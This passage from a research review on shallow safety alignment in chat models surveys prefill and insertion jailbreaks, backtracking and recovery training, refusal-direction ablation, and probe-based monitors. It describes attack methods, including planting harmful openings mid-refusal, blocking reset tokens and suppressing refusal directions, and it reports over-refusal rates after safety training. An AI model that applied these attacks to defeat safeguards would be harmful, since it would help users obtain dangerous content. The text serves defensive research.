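Their theorem extends this effect to many training steps. The first step barely changes the model's predictions of late tokens, so it still gives those tokens a probability close to 1, and the next step barely changes the predictions either. After a fixed number of steps, the predictions at late positions are still within a chosen distance of the base model's. The theorem covers supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model to favour one reply over another.

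The theorem rests on strong assumptions:

- The base model is nearly certain of the late tokens in both the refusals and the harmful answers.
- The scores, the probabilities and the loss all respond smoothly to changes in the weights, within fixed limits.
- The learning rate is small, and it must be smaller the more steps the training takes.

The theorem's result depends partly on its limit on the learning rate, which restricts in advance how far training can change the model. The theorem also assumes that training succeeds on the early tokens, so it proves only that the model's predictions for the late tokens do not change.

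The measured probabilities support only a weaker version of the first assumption. Lyu and colleagues tested the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The average probability of the actual next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off at around 0.5. They note that this is high for ordinary language, where many words would fit, but they don't claim that it meets the assumption.

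If the probability is 0.5, then ε is about 0.5 and √(2ε) is about 1, so the bound no longer guarantees a small gradient. An average of 0.5 could still include many tokens the model is almost sure of. The mechanism may well be real, but the theorem doesn't show how strong it is in an actual chat model.

Qi and colleagues found more direct evidence about gradients, though by removing safety training rather than adding it. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful answers, the loss and gradients were much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones. This is what one would expect if the model assigned low probability to the harmful openings but could easily predict the text after them. Six training steps raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88%.

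Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, reaches a similar conclusion by analysing training that penalises the expected harm of replies the model generates itself. Let h be the expected harm of the finished reply, given the tokens so far. Each position's contribution to the gradient equals the covariance between h and the direction of weight change that would make the chosen token more likely.

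If the first k tokens already settle whether a reply is harmful, the next token can't change h. The covariance is then zero, and later positions receive no training signal at all. Young calls the smallest such k the harm horizon. (Image diffusion has a loose parallel in critical windows, the narrow ranges of denoising steps in which particular features of an image take shape.)

Lyu and colleagues argue that a late token has little effect on training because the model already predicts it, while Young argues that this is because the token no longer influences whether the reply is harmful. Both could be partly right. Young concludes that more data or better optimisation won't help unless developers also change the training objective, for example by penalising a failure to recover.

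Young's paper is purely theoretical, and a sharp harm horizon is an idealisation. For example, Gemma-7B sometimes refuses partway through a harmful answer, so the first words don't always determine whether the full answer is harmful. Young also proves a weaker result for such cases, where positions with little influence on harm receive a weak signal instead of none.

All positions in a reply share the same weights, so training on the early tokens can also change the model's predictions for later ones. Young argues that these changes are unrelated to harm, and predicts that a chat model may differ from its base model late in a harmful answer without being any better at recovering. Nobody appears to have tested this yet.

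### A harmful span inside a refusal

If models tend to continue whatever text they are in the middle of, harmful text should be able to redirect a reply at any point. Lyu and colleagues tested this with a "random insertion attack", in which they cut off a refusal at a random point, added the first words of a harmful answer, and let the model continue. A reply might begin "I cannot fulfill your request", continue refusing, and then switch to "To make a bomb, you can".

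The attack succeeded more than 75% of the time against both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B on the 330 requests that Qi and colleagues had also used. Longer spans of harmful tokens generally worked better, but even 10 could redirect a reply that had so far been a refusal.

The researchers then trained one version of Llama-2-7B-Chat further on ordinary refusals and another on refusing after a planted harmful opening of 50 tokens. The second method is a form of the training that Qi and colleagues had proposed. On both versions, the researchers compared insertions with ordinary prefills of the same length.

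| Extra training | Prefill, 25 tokens | Insertion, 25 tokens | Prefill, 100 tokens | Insertion, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75% | 77% | 84% | 86% |
| Refusals after a planted opening | 4% | 18% | 21% | 34% |

For the version with ordinary refusal training, the refusal before the harmful span gave no protection. The simplest form of the odds example does not predict this. It assumes that a reply either complies or refuses from start to finish, so a long stretch of refusal should be strong evidence that the reply is a refusal. The model seems to give more weight to the most recent words, or to allow for replies that change direction.

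This result is compatible with shallow alignment. If safety training hardly changes the later positions, harmful text planted there should work about as well as harmful text at the start. The stronger evidence that depth is not the only problem comes from the version trained on planted openings. It had learned to recover from harmful text at the start of a reply, but the same amount of harmful text placed after a refusal succeeded over four times as often as at the start with 25 tokens, and about 1.6 times as often with 100.

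With 25 tokens, the gap was even wider for Llama-3.1-8B after the same training: prefills succeeded 1% of the time and insertions 18%. For Gemma-2-9B, the rates were 7% and 13% with 25 tokens, but nearly equal with 100 tokens, at 23% and 25%. Training on planted openings therefore carries over largely but not completely to insertions. Lyu and colleagues conclude that a model should learn to break off harmful text wherever it begins, and they propose a training method that places such text throughout the reply.

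The success rates are probably too high. Lyu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the next 50 tokens contained none of the phrases on a list of common refusals, so a meaningless continuation or an unusually worded refusal would count as a success. They found a success rate of 75% after 25 planted tokens for a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat with extra refusal training. Qi and colleagues, who used GPT-4 as a judge, found 56% after 20 tokens for Llama-2-7B-Chat itself.

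Since the same rule applied to prefills and insertions, the comparison between them should be more reliable than the rates. But the rule could still favour insertions somewhat, because a model that has already written "I cannot fulfill your request" may return to its refusal without repeating a standard phrase, which the rule would count as a successful attack.

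## Training models to recover after a bad opening

Ordinary safety training data contains almost no examples of a harmful answer that breaks off into a refusal. The most direct remedy is to write such examples and train on them, and researchers have tried this in several ways since 2024. In some versions the model refuses but leaves the harmful text in place, while in others it signals the program running it to delete the text.

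### Refusing after a harmful beginning

Qi and colleagues built each training example from a harmful request and a reply, which they made by splicing a refusal onto the first k tokens of a harmful answer. In one example, the request is for bomb-making instructions and the reply starts "Step 1: Gather phosphorus I cannot fulfill your request."

The reason for doing so is easiest to see if the probability of a harmful answer is split in two:

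P(first token) × P(rest of the answer | first token)

The probability that a model gives a particular harmful answer is the probability of the answer's first token times the probability of the rest given that token. Safety training could reduce the first probability to 0 and leave the second at 1. The model would then never give the harmful answer by itself, but an attacker who planted the first token would always get the rest. Training on spliced examples, in which a refusal follows a harmful opening, also lowers the probability that the model continues the answer after planted openings of many lengths.

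The loss has two parts:

loss = α × [−log P(refusal | request, first k harmful tokens)] + (1 − α) × [−log P(usual reply | harmless request)]

The harmful tokens appear only in the input, so the training doesn't teach the model to write them. The second part trains the model to keep giving its usual replies to everyday instructions, since otherwise it might learn to refuse everything. Qi and colleagues set α to 0.2 and applied the method to Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 256 harmful requests. They set k to 0 half the time, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise drew it uniformly at random from 1 to 100.

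After this training, the planted text stays in the reply, but the model is more likely to follow it with a refusal. The procedure for generating replies at run time does not change.

In the original 2024 results, the training cut the attack success rate from 42% to 3% after 5 planted tokens, and from 57% to under 5% after 40. It also helped against attacks it didn't include, such as GCG, whose success rate on AdvBench fell from 66% to 19%. Fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo the model's safety training, although in several cases it did so less completely than it had without the recovery training.

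These tests used planted openings of at most 40 tokens, well within the range of the training examples, so they provide little evidence about what happens when the harmful text is longer than any the model was trained on.

### Starting again

A refusal that follows harmful text leaves that text in the reply. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) trained models to discard the text by writing a special reset token and starting a new reply.

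The first training stage is supervised. Each example contains a request, an unsafe beginning, the reset token and a safe reply. To choose where the unsafe beginning ends, the researchers cut an unsafe reply at random points until a safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, flagged the fragment. This ensured that the model had something harmful to react to. The loss is:

loss = −log P(reset token, safe reply | request, unsafe beginning) − log P(safe reply | request)

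After this stage, the Llama-3-8B version reset in only 0.2% of its replies to a set of harmful requests. After a second stage, which used direct preference optimisation, it reset in about 50%. Some of the preference pairs favour a reply that begins unsafely, resets and then continues safely over an unsafe reply with no reset. Other pairs discourage needless resets by favouring a safe reply with no reset over one that resets partway through and then turns unsafe.

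At run time, the program serving the model deletes everything up to and including the reset token before it returns the reply. The deleted text remains in the model's context and may help the model write a safer reply.

Training with backtracking lowered the success rate of attacks that used short planted openings from 85% to 3% on Llama-3-8B and from 50% to 12% on Gemma-2-2B. The comparison models started from the same base models and were trained on the same data without backtracking. The Llama model with backtracking reset in 99% of its replies to this attack, although its training had included no attacks.

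On harmful requests, resets made users wait an average of one second longer for the first visible word, and the system produced about 12% less usable text per second. The models almost never reset on ordinary questions, so the delay would rarely affect normal use.

### Deleting only the harmful part

Starting again is wasteful if a model has written several pages of good code and then one offensive comment. In *BSAFE*, Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to replace only the offending part of a reply. When the reply contains a violation, the model writes a backtrack token, repeats the offending passage exactly, writes a replace token, and gives a safe replacement before continuing the answer.

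One example is an answer about good leadership that says "He is smart and confident", which the correction changes to "They are smart and confident". A refusal would make no sense here. The training loss covers the backtrack token and everything after it, but not the original violation. Each policy, such as toxicity or bias, has its own pair of tokens, so an operator can make one kind of correction more or less likely without affecting the others.

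The researchers used Gemma2 27B to write 128,000 training questions and answers with harmful passages and corrections. They then tested the method on 100 answers that began helpfully and turned harmful partway through. The attack succeeded 52% of the time against the ordinary instruction-tuned Gemma2 9B, 45% against a version trained to reset, and 9% against the version trained with BSAFE.

The gap between resetting and BSAFE is hard to interpret. The test cases follow the same pattern as BSAFE's training data, which probably helps it. The paper also credits the reset method partly to Qi and colleagues, who used no reset token, so it isn't clear how the researchers trained the comparison model. On harmful answers from Qi and colleagues' test set, attack success on the same model fell from 61% to 6%, which is better evidence that BSAFE itself works.

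In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) later found that training on BSAFE-style data can worsen a model's chat answers, a drawback that BSAFE's mathematics tests had not shown. They had Gemini 2.0 compare answers to questions from real chatbot conversations, and a model trained on such data won only 28% of comparisons with an ordinary instruction-tuned model. They attribute this to the generic, lower-quality answers in the data.

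Their new version starts from a good answer by the model they are training and inserts a harmful passage into it. The correct continuation is then simply the rest of the original answer, which is on-policy text. A model trained this way won 49% of comparisons. (The paper's formula leaves the inserted passage out of the model's input. This is presumably a slip, since the model would otherwise have nothing to retract.)

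The new version also replaces the repeated passage with a number. The model names the type of violation and then writes a single token meaning, for example, "go back 12 tokens". The program removes those 12 tokens from what the user sees, and the model continues from there. This used about 73 fewer tokens per correction than BSAFE.

### Adding reinforcement learning

After supervised training, Sel, Keshava and colleagues let the model generate its own replies, and a second language model, the critic, looked for violations. The rewards were:

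- +1 for a reply with no violation
- −1 for a violation that the model did not try to retract
- +1 for retracting a violation and continuing safely and usefully
- −0.2 for retracting a violation but continuing badly
- −0.5 for retracting text that contained no violation

These numbers determine how likely a violation must be before a model should backtrack. Suppose a passage has probability q of containing a violation, and the model always repairs violations well. Retracting the passage earns q − 0.5(1 − q) on average, while leaving it earns (1 − q) − q. Retracting is better if q is above 3/7, or about 43%. If the model's repairs always fail, the threshold rises to about 65%.

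The full loss also includes the supervised examples, with a weight of 0.1, so that the model doesn't forget the format.

The researchers tested Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Attacks that planted harmful text after a harmless start succeeded on 68–81% of requests with the ordinary models. Supervised backtracking training alone reduced this to 3–6%, and adding reinforcement learning left it at 3–7%. On harmful requests with no planted text, however, reinforcement learning reduced the rate of harmful answers from 14–17% to 1–2%.

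The supervised examples account for nearly all the recovery from planted text. Reinforcement learning mainly helped with replies the model wrote entirely by itself, which were also the kind it practised on during that training. Scores on four tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics stayed within about half a percentage point of the original models' scores.

Most of the researchers behind these backtracking methods worked at Meta or Google. They ran their experiments on open-weight models and don't report using the methods in a product.

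### If the attacker controls decoding

The backtracking papers assume that an attacker can't manipulate the special tokens. Zhang, Chi and colleagues state explicitly that the attacker may know the model's weights but cannot put the reset token in a prompt or change its probability. That is reasonable for a hosted service, but not for a model the attacker has downloaded. Someone running the model themselves can set the reset token's probability to zero, or let the model reset and read the text that the service's program would have deleted.

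In tests without planted text, Zhang, Chi and colleagues' Llama model gave harmful answers about twice as often when they strongly lowered the reset token's score. That would be roughly 3% of requests, still below the comparison model's 5%.

The effect was much larger for the model trained with reinforcement learning. When Sel, Keshava and colleagues blocked all its backtracking tokens, harmful answers rose from 1% to 18%, compared with 24% for the ordinary instruction-tuned model. Most of its safety therefore depended on tokens that anyone running the model could block. Neither group combined blocking these tokens with a planted opening, though an attacker with the weights would probably do both.

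An attack is harder when the attacker can change only the prompt. Zhang, Chi and colleagues modified GCG to search for a suffix that produces a harmful answer and prevents a reset at every token. The modified version succeeded on 21% of requests with the Llama model, compared with 17% for ordinary GCG.

Qi and colleagues' method has no special token to block, so an attacker would have to suppress refusals in general, for example by banning common refusal words or by sampling many times and keeping the most harmful reply. Repeated sampling also weakens backtracking. With ten tries per request and no planted text, the backtracking Llama model gave at least one harmful answer to 16% of requests, while the comparison model did so for 66%.

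### Training on the worst insertion

Models trained on planted openings recover less well when the harmful text comes after the start of a refusal. Lyu and colleagues therefore trained models on that case. For each harmful request, they cut a refusal at 32 random positions and added the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer at each cut. They then trained the model only on the partial reply from which it was most likely to continue the harmful answer.

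To find that reply, they gave each candidate a score:

score = average log P(next harmful tokens | partial reply) − highest average log P(refusal phrase | partial reply)

Training chooses partial replies using a score that is high when the model strongly favours continuing the harmful text over returning to a refusal. The refusal term in the score uses whichever of four short refusal phrases the model finds most likely. The loss for the chosen partial reply is −log P(refusal | partial reply), and as in Qi and colleagues' method, an additional loss term preserves replies to harmless instructions. Training repeats the choice as the model changes, so it keeps moving to the positions where the model is currently weakest. The method does not change generation at run time.

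The method worked well against the attack it was designed for. With 100 harmful tokens inserted into a refusal, the attack succeeded 6% of the time on Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 34% after training on planted openings. The rates were 10% and 35% on Llama-3.1-8B, and 7% and 25% on Gemma-2-9B.

Against ordinary prefills of 100 tokens, the new training worked better than training on planted openings for Llama-3.1-8B, equally well for Llama-2-7B-Chat and worse for Gemma-2-9B. In the new training, at least one token of the refusal always came before the harmful text, so these models were never trained on a pure prefill. They still did about as well as the models trained on planted openings, which suggests that they learned something more general than how to handle harmful text in one position.

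### Refusing in more than one way

Coalson and Hong (2026) trained for recovery less directly in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*. As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. In many chat models, removing a single direction from these activations stops the model from refusing. Coalson and Hong call such models fail-open, because one failure disables the whole safeguard.

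Their method finds a direction that the model relies on to refuse, removes it, and trains the model to refuse without it. It then looks for a new direction and repeats the process ten times, removing all the directions found so far. If the columns of a matrix Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span those directions, each activation h becomes:

h′ = h − QQᵀh

The loss on harmful requests is −log P(refusal | request), calculated with these altered activations. On harmless requests, the researchers leave the activations unchanged and penalise the KL divergence from the original model's predictions. They remove nothing at run time, so the model can use all its ways of refusing. An attack that suppresses one should leave others working.

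No training example contained a planted opening. Even so, the average attack success rate of prefills with 5 to 25 tokens fell from 49.6% to 21.7% across five models. After training, the rate was at most 5.5% on Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B.

The average hides the method's failure against prefills on Llama3-8B, where they still succeeded on 83.5–87.5% of requests. Yet the method worked better on this model than on any other against attacks that change only the prompt. Six such attacks succeeded on an average of 0.5% of requests, so a test with prompt attacks alone would have made the model look very safe. Coalson and Hong accept that some models may still need training on prefills.

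Conversely, training on planted openings can make it harder to disable refusals by removing a direction. After Qi and colleagues' training, Llama3-8B answered only 2% of harmful requests when its main refusal direction was removed, compared with 92% for the original model. On Gemma2-9B, however, the rate fell only from 60% to 43%. Another method, DeepRefusal, trains models on harmful openings while randomly removing the refusal direction.

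All these experiments used models that answer without a separate reasoning stage. Coalson and Hong warn that models trained to reason may refuse through different internal mechanisms, so the results may not apply to them.

### Does recovery extend to longer openings?

An attacker can plant a longer harmful opening than any the model saw in training. Lyu and colleagues' tests show the effect on a small scale, because every harmful span in their training examples was 50 tokens long. The table gives the attack success rate by prefill length.

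| Model | Training | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 75 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Planted openings | 4% | 9% | 13% | 21% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Worst insertion | 7% | 11% | 14% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Planted openings | 1% | 4% | 21% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Worst insertion | 2% | 4% | 11% | 23% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Planted openings | 7% | 14% | 22% | 23% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Worst insertion | 14% | 18% | 27% | 29% |

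Attack success rises with the length of the planted opening in every row. For Llama-3.1-8B trained on planted openings, it jumps from 4% to 21% just past the length used in training, but it rises more gradually in the other rows. Varying the length in training, as Qi and colleagues did, might help. Lyu and colleagues mention this option but leave it for later work.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues took a version of Gemma-2-9B trained with Qi and colleagues' method and tested it on the first 500 tokens of long harmful answers. If the training followed the original recipe, these openings were five times as long as the longest one in the training data.

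The trained model refused 47% to 61% of requests, depending on the set of requests, compared with 0% to 1.3% for the original Gemma-2-9B. So the training generalises well beyond the lengths it covers, but at this depth the model still fails to refuse about half the time.

The true recovery rate could differ somewhat, because this test, like Lyu and colleagues', checked only for standard refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens.

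Zhang, Estornell and colleagues conclude that such training only moves the point of failure deeper into the response and leads to an arms race between attackers and developers. They found a similar limit in Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model they describe as strongly deep-aligned, which refused less than 25% of AdvBench requests after 100 planted tokens. Outsiders can't repeat this test on Anthropic's newest models through its interface, which now rejects prefills for them.

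The value of training a model to recover from a long harmful opening depends partly on where the opening comes from. An attacker who already has 500 tokens of a harmful answer has less need of the model, unless a weaker model wrote those tokens and the attacker wants a stronger one to finish the answer. A model can also produce a long harmful opening without an attacker and not correct course until much later.

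### What recovery training costs

Qi and colleagues measured only a small loss of helpfulness from their training. Llama-2-7B-Chat won 51.8% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model before the training and 49.5% after it. The test didn't focus on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, where over-refusal is most likely.

Coalson and Hong tested such requests when they compared Qi and colleagues' method with their own. The table shows each model before and after Qi and colleagues' training. XSTest consists of harmless requests that sound harmful, and MT-Bench scores conversations out of 10. The last column averages results over six attacks that change only the prompt.

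| Model | XSTest requests answered | MT-Bench | Accuracy on six benchmarks | Prompt attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 72% → 30% | 6.0 → 5.0 | 59% → 57% | 14% → 2% |
| Llama3-8B | 98% → 26% | 6.4 → 3.8 | 61% → 59% | 11% → 2% |
| Gemma2-2B | 98% → 40% | 6.8 → 4.0 | 61% → 46% | 41% → 3% |
| Gemma2-9B | 100% → 100% | 6.8 → 6.8 | 68% → 51% | 48% → 40% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94% → 98% | 7.0 → 4.8 | 68% → 64% | 29% → 9% |

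Three of the five models became much more likely to refuse harmless requests that sound harmful. They still answered about 97% of ordinary instructions, so a developer who tested only those would miss the problem. Qwen2.5-14B showed no increase in over-refusal, but its conversation score fell sharply.

Gemma2-9B avoided over-refusal but gained little protection against prompt attacks. One attack, which reverses the order of the words in the request, succeeded 82% of the time both before and after the training. Coalson and Hong found that this attack almost completely suppressed the model's refusal direction, and that restoring the direction reduced the attack's success rate to zero. The model had apparently learned to recover from planted text but still relied on one main way of refusing.

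Zhang, Estornell and colleagues also found no increase in over-refusal on Gemma-2-9B, which refused 14.0% of harmless XSTest requests before the training and 12.8% after it. The effect on over-refusal therefore seems to depend heavily on the model, and perhaps on how carefully developers balance harmful and harmless examples for each one.

Coalson and Hong's method did better on most of these measures. With it, Llama3-8B, for instance, still answered 92% of the XSTest requests and kept a conversation score of 6.1. The comparison favours their method somewhat, because its training data included 200 other XSTest requests. The test used only 50 requests, so each accounts for two percentage points.

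## Harm signals that survive a planted opening, and defences that use them

A model that continues a harmful planted opening may still internally represent the request as harmful. If it does, a developer could use that signal to stop the reply without training the model to recover. Researchers study such signals mainly with linear probes and activation patching.

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a property of a text, such as whether a request is harmful, from a weighted sum of the model's activations. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it.

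Activation patching tests whether particular activations affect a model's behaviour. A researcher changes those activations while the model is running, often to values from another run, and checks whether the output changes.

### A strong harm reading and no refusal

In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) applied both tools to small chat models. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused all 100 harmful requests taken from AdvBench when it wrote the whole reply itself, but only 3% when the reply had to begin with "Sure, here is". For the requests that the model then answered, a probe on the last token of the prompt gave an average harm score of 0.975 out of 1, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests.

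The prefill cannot change this reading, because a chat model's activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, and the planted words come after the prompt. The reading was high, however, which shows that failure to detect the harm in the request does not explain why the model complied.

Three other models with up to 3.8 billion parameters also had high harm readings but refused at most 5% of requests after the same opening. Larger models refused somewhat more often, at rates of 24% for Qwen2.5-7B and 15% for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium.

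The harm score is somewhat related to whether the model refuses. With a weaker opening, "I understand you're asking", Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered the other 29. In random pairs of one refused and one answered request, the refused request had the higher harm score 63% to 72% of the time, depending on which layer the probe read. The correlation is modest and the sample is small, but the result is consistent with the idea that a strong opening overrides a harm signal that would otherwise affect whether the model refuses.

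### Three ways to bring refusal back

Kwon then tried to restore refusal during the attack by changing Qwen2.5-1.5B's activations or what it could attend to. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model refused, which was 3% or less without any change. The "early part" covers the planted words, the first seven to nine generated tokens, or both, depending on the test.

| Change during the attack | Early part only | Late part only | Both parts | Control |
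|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the harm direction | 42% | 6% | 41% | 14% |
| Transplant the refusing state | 74% | – | 78% | 0% |
| Block attention to the prefill | 24% | 4% | 29% | 1% |

The first test adds the harm direction, the direction in the activations along which the probe's harm score rises. Adding it to the first half of a short stretch of the reply worked as well as adding it throughout, while adding it to the second half had almost no effect, even at double strength.

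The 14% control figure comes from a related run, in which the harm direction restored refusal on 48% of requests and random directions of the same size restored it on 14% on average. So part of the effect comes from disturbing the model at all. When Kwon computed the harm direction from one set of requests and tested it on another, it restored refusal on 42%, compared with 13% for random directions.

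An earlier, more dramatic version of this test failed its control. Replacing all the activations at the start of the reply with average values from harmful prompts fully restored refusal, but average values from harmless prompts did the same, because the replacement itself broke the continuation.

Adding the harm direction only to the tokens the model generated, not the planted ones, restored refusal in at most 3% of cases. The method's success also depended on the wording of the opening. It restored 86% of refusals after a bare "Sure," but at most 12% after an opening that promised a detailed step-by-step guide.

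For the second test, Kwon averaged the model's activations during normal refusals, subtracted their average during the attack, and added the difference to the model's activations during new attacks. The 100 test requests were separate from the 260 used to compute the difference. Refusal rose to 74%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. With the same procedure on Phi-3-mini, the refusal rate was 69%.

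This is the largest of the three effects, but it is less surprising than it may look because the transplanted activations came from a model that was already writing a refusal. They could therefore carry the wording of a refusal as well as the decision to refuse. If they only forced refusal words, however, the model should also have started refusing harmless requests, and its refusal rate on those rose only from 12% to 18% with the same prefill.

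The third test uses attention, the operation that brings information from earlier tokens into the one a model is processing. Kwon blocked attention from the first few generated tokens to the planted words and, as a control, blocked an equal amount of attention to other parts of the prompt. Only blocking attention to the planted words restored refusals (24% against 1%), and it also cut the share of replies with harmful instructions from 51% to 18%. The effect is partial, and the method cannot change the first generated token, because the model predicts that token while processing the last planted word.

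### Ordinary continuation or suppressed safety

These results have two possible explanations. The planted words might suppress a safety mechanism, which recovers when the model can no longer attend to them. Or the model might continue the text it sees, as any language model does, and refuse when that text has less influence.

Kwon tested this on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has no safety mechanism to suppress. The same block on attention to the prefill reduced harmful content from 64% to 25% of replies, while the control left it at 64%. On the 7-billion-parameter base model, the block reduced harmful content from 68% to 30%, compared with 66% under the control. If the prefill worked mainly by suppressing safety, the block should have mattered much less in these models.

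The base and chat models therefore depend on the planted words in similar ways, which suggests ordinary continuation. This agrees with the odds calculation for "Sure, here is how to", which also needed nothing specific to safety. The main difference appears when the block weakens the harmful continuation. The chat model shifts 24% of the lost probability to refusal words, compared with 3% in the base model.

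The control shows that a model can depend on the prefill without any safety mechanism, but a chat model could also have some active suppression. Kwon leaves open whether the extra tendency to refuse comes from a suppressed mechanism becoming active again or is just a learned fallback.

The study has other limits:

- Kwon is a single independent researcher, and ran the full set of causal tests on only two models, with 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters.
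- On the 7-billion-parameter chat model, blocking attention removed harmful content but did not bring back refusals.
- A fixed list of phrases decided what counted as a refusal. This matters less for the basic attack, because Kwon read a sample of the replies without a refusal phrase and found harmful content in 45 of 48. It matters more when the harm direction is added, since many of the remaining replies were then harmless evasions that the list missed.

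### Refusal fades along the prefix

A planted opening does not change the harm signal at the prompt, but the model also computes new activations for every planted word. *J-Anchor* tracked harm and refusal signals across those words. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that the two can change independently. Shifting a model's activations along the harm direction makes it treat harmless instructions as harmful, while shifting them along the refusal direction tends to produce refusals without changing whether the model judges the instructions harmful.

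The measurements use a Jacobian lens, which estimates how activations in a middle layer affect the words the model later produces. The refusal score is high if the activations favour words such as "sorry" and "cannot", and the harm score is high if they favour words such as "illegal" and "dangerous". Both scores are in standard deviations above the average for harmless requests.

The researchers analysed 572 attacks on Llama-3.1-8B that used the same opening, "Sure! Here are the detailed step-by-step instructions you asked for:". In the 383 successful attacks, the refusal score fell from 1.57 at the first planted token to 0.72 at the last, while the harm score fell only from 1.55 to 1.30. In the text the model then generated freely, the refusal score averaged 0.23 and the harm score 1.15. In the failed attacks, the refusal score was 1.66 at the last planted token and stayed close to that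 afterwards.

The refusal score falls faster than the harm score only when the decline is measured from the first planted word. In successful attacks, the harm score had already dropped from 3.80 to 1.55 between the assistant header and that word. In failed attacks, the refusal and harm scores fell by nearly the same amount between the header and the end of the prefix (1.89 and 1.81, respectively).

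Kwon found that the harm reading at the start of the reply was low after "Sure, here is", but even lower after "Here's a fun fact:". Readings at planted tokens partly reflect the wording of those tokens, so a planted agreement might lower a refusal score simply because it is worded as an agreement. That can't explain the gap in refusal scores between successful and failed attacks, because they shared the same opening. But the failed attacks already had a higher refusal score at the first planted word, so some of the gap probably comes from differences between the requests.

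Attacks that change only the prompt produce a different pattern. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied three such attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in *HARC*. Each weakened the harm signal, the refusal signal or both at the prompt. The harm signal returned during the reply, even when an attack had hidden it at the prompt. With two of the attacks, the refusal signal also returned strongly, but too late to change the reply. *HARC* defined its directions differently from *J-Anchor*, which may partly explain the contrast. In both studies, though, activations during a harmful reply indicate harm.

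### Monitoring the prompt

The simplest defence is to check the request and ignore the reply. A prefill cannot change activations at the prompt, so it cannot hide a harmful request from a probe that reads them. In Kwon's test, such a probe flagged every attacked request and no harmless ones. Because the probe's input is identical with and without the attack, this result shows only its ordinary accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts. External input classifiers such as Llama Guard already check the prompt.

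The probe got its perfect score on an easy test. Kwon trained it on requests from AdvBench. Its average score fell to 0.49 on the harmful requests in XSTest, which have a different style, and it flagged 12% of XSTest's harmless requests. Training on a wider mix of harmful requests raised its scores on XSTest's harmful requests but also raised the false alarm rate to 64%.

Prompt monitoring also misses disguised requests and harmful text planted after a harmless request. Catching these requires checking the reply.

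### Any-Depth Alignment

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang and colleagues use the assistant header for this check. In safety training, a model learns to decide whether to help or refuse immediately after the header. Inserting the header again partway through a reply makes the model decide again, and it can now use the harmful text as evidence.

The first version lets the model reconsider:

1. The program running the model pauses at regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens.
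2. It makes a temporary copy of the conversation and adds the assistant header to the end of the partial reply.
3. The model generates up to 20 more tokens in that copy.
4. If these contain a refusal, the program sends the refusal to the user and stops. Otherwise it discards the copy and the original reply continues.

This defence needs no training, but it works only if the model tends to refuse. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95% even after 500 planted tokens, but was less effective on a DeepSeek model with weaker safety training.

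The second version replaces step 3 with a linear probe. The program adds the header, reads the activations at one of the header's tokens and stops the reply if the probe classifies them as harmful. This also works on the DeepSeek model because the model does not have to write a refusal.

Zhang and colleagues trained the probes on readings taken every 25 tokens from harmful and harmless replies. Probes on the header were more than 99.5% accurate on held-out readings, and consistently better than probes on the last word of the reply. Harmful and harmless conversations were hard to tell apart before the reply began, but became easier to separate as it grew. Kwon's probe had no such difficulty at the prompt, probably because AdvBench requests are openly harmful, while many of the requests in Zhang's data come from a set built to include disguised ones.

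The table shows results for Gemma-2-9B after 500 planted tokens, across four sets of harmful requests. The false alarms come from harmless XSTest requests and from MMLU, a set of exam questions. "Asking the model" means prompting it to judge whether its previous answer was harmful. The last two rows show separate classifier models from Meta and IBM.

| Check | Harmful replies stopped | False alarms, XSTest | False alarms, MMLU |
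|---|---|---|---|
| Header, model reconsiders | 79–94% | 6.2% | 0.6% |
| Header, probe | 99.7–100% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Asking the model | 95–99% | 20.6% | 3.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 91–95% | 1.3% | 13.2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (8B) | 96–99.6% | 8.6% | 3.1% |

The probe does best in every column, but the test favours it in two ways. The harmful replies used to train it seem to come from the same fine-tuned GPT model that wrote the planted openings, so it may partly be detecting that model's style. Its 0.4% false-alarm rate also leaves out refusals by Gemma itself, which refuses 14% of the XSTest requests without any defence.

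The header checks also keep working after the model is trained further. In a version of Gemma-2-9B trained to recover from planted openings, 50 steps of ordinary instruction tuning cut the refusal rate after 100 planted tokens from 90% to 10%, but the header probe still stopped more than 99% of these replies after 1,000 steps. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmful answers, the probe still stopped about 90%.

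Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a similar check with different words in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*. At random points in the original model's reply, they temporarily add "Note that this is" and use a separately fine-tuned copy of the model to measure the probability of the continuation "illegal and unethical". On Qwen2.5-7B, the average share of attacks blocked across seven kinds of attack rose from 31% to 95%. These attacks all changed the prompt, so the result may not carry over to prefills.

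### J-Anchor

Any-Depth Alignment stops a harmful reply, whereas J-Anchor tries to make the model itself turn to a refusal. It stores the refusal and harm scores that the model had before the planted text, and uses them to correct the activations afterwards:

1. The program reads both scores at the word "assistant" in the header. The attacker's words come later, so they cannot affect this reading.
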